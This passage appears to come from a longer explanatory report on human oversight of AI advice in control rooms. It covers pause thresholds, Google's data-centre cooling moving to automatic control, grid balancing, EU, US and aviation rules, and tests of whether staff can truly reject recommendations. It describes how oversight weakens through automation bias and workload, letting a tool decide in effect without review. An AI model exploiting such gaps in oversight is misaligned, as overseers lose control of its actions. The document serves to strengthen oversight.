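Suppose an organization can tolerate flaws in 2% of an AI system's recommendations and plans to pause the system if reviewers find six or more flawed ones among the first 100. If the true rate is 2%, this rule would trigger a needless pause about 1.5% of the time. If the true rate is 8%, it would trigger a pause about 82% of the time. A threshold of three would catch more bad systems, but it would also pause one with a 2% rate about a third of the time. The right threshold depends on how much harm a flaw can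 do, and the organization can't choose it sensibly after seeing the count.

A falling rejection rate can be a warning. If staff rejected 15% of recommendations in the first month and 2% in the fourth, either the software has improved or staff have stopped checking. Reviewers can tell which by checking whether the advice changed.

The person on shift should be able to suspend the tool without asking anyone, because a few hours without recommendations do little harm compared with following bad ones. The tool can stay off until someone who was not on shift has read the record and decides to restart it. If a control room cannot run for a few hours without the tool, its introduction has already gone too far.

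### From advice to automatic control

If the trial goes well, people may ask why an operator has to approve each recommendation. Google's data centres moved away from this requirement. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, July 2016) describes how neural networks recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers, which operators then applied. The 40% refers to the energy used for cooling during a test in which staff turned the recommendations on and off.

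Two years later, Gasparik, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the software now controlled the cooling directly. Operators had learned from its advice, for instance that spreading the load across more equipment used less energy. But they complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Approval had become a chore, which made it a weak safeguard.

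Under the new arrangement, the software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and chooses the actions that should use the least energy within its safety limits. It discards actions whose results it cannot predict confidently. The data centre's own control system then checks the instructions against limits set by operators, and takes over using ordinary rules if the AI fails. Operators can leave AI control at any time. Compared with the centres' past performance, savings averaged 12% at the start and around 30% after some months. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller savings from later trials in other people's buildings, about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites.

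Cooling suits automatic control unusually well because the software makes the same kind of decision hundreds of times a day, a meter shows the result soon afterwards, and a server hall warms slowly enough for someone to step in. An untried switching plan has none of these advantages if its weakness appears only when a particular line fails.

Grid balancing has a similar division of work. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, buys control energy from power plants that can quickly raise or lower their output. When the frequency or the exchange with neighbouring countries drifts from its target, a central controller automatically activates secondary control energy, because no person could send the signals fast enough. For longer imbalances, operators have traditionally activated tertiary control energy themselves. Software that chooses and activates tertiary offers takes over some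 of that judgment. This task is a better candidate for automation than choosing a new topology, because each offer has a known size and price, and operators can soon see from the frequency whether the choice was adequate.

On EASA's scale, Google's cooling software moved from Level 1, where it assists a person who decides, to Level 2, where it acts automatically under human oversight. SMART corresponds to Level 1, although EASA's levels do not bind the FAA. A tool can also gradually move to a higher level without any announcement if reviewers approve its advice so routinely that the software is in effect deciding.

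### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority and support are the most demanding of these for a control room, because a supervisor with the authority to refuse advice also needs enough time to examine it.

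The duties cover AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, water, gas or heating, and in running some other infrastructure. A program that protects the grid from dangerous overloads could count as a safety component, but one that only looks for cheaper ways to relieve congestion might not, even though operators could make the same mistakes with both. The Act as passed applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as electricity supply.

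The Act's high-risk duties apply to air traffic systems only indirectly, because the EU must take them into account when it writes aviation safety rules. EASA's work on levels contributes to those rules. Its 2024 concept paper divides Level 2 into "cooperation", in which the software carries out tasks that a person has assigned to it in advance, and "collaboration", in which the person and the software work towards a shared goal and can adjust who does what. Developers have to demonstrate more when the software can act more freely.

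In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, lists AI used in "traffic control systems" as a use presumed to be high-impact. Such AI needs testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough training for its operators. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had put SMART in this category. It is unclear whether SMART belongs there, because the memorandum is aimed at AI whose output is a principal basis for important decisions, and the FAA describes SMART as a planning layer whose advice staff can refuse. The right to refuse is a poor reason for lighter requirements if it is weak in practice.

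Guidance for industrial plants is voluntary. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several other countries, advises companies to learn how the AI can fail, ask whether the task needs AI, test and govern the AI, keep people in charge, and have a safe fallback if it breaks down. For grids, NERC's existing standards matter more than any AI rule. They require certified operators in real-time positions and hold the grid company responsible for reliability, whether a person or an AI suggested the action.

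### When a right to reject is real

These rules all rely on a person who can refuse a recommendation, but that person may not have time to check every one. Suppose a local traffic manager receives 12 recommendations an hour, a proper check takes four minutes, and other duties leave 20 minutes of each hour free. The manager can check only five. If the other seven lapse, the facility loses whatever they would have saved. If they go ahead, they do so without review by anyone at the facility, even though the manager had the right to refuse them.

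SMART has an advantage over most tools because a flight still at the gate can usually wait a few minutes for an answer. Staffing is the greater worry, because the United States is short of air traffic controllers and the lawmakers warned that overworked people rely too much on automated advice. Controllers at Shannon accepted more of the advice when traffic was busy, which is consistent with that warning. SMART also uses staffing levels as an input, so it may send a facility the most advice when the fewest people are there to judge it.

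Managers may also lack the information to judge a recommendation. A manager who sees only "reroute these four flights" can refuse on instinct or accept on trust. To refuse for a reason, the manager needs to see the forecast behind the recommendation, the sectors that would receive the extra traffic, and what happens if the flights keep their original route. The manager must also be able to give that reason without having to defend it for days afterward. People will accept recommendations if accepting takes one click and refusing takes a written justification and a call to Warrenton.

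A control room can test whether staff are able to use their right to reject AI advice. Trainers can put flawed recommendations into a simulator session at the normal pace with a full team, then repeat the session with two people missing. If the full team catches nine out of ten and the reduced team catches five, staff's ability to reject bad advice depends on how many people are on shift. The control room can also check its records of live operations. If rejections disappear on the busiest days while the quality of the advice stays the same, staff have probably run out of time to check it.

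The remedy on such days is to send less advice. The software could hold back recommendations that save only a few minutes and forward the two or three that matter most, or the supervisor could switch the software off until the relief arrives.
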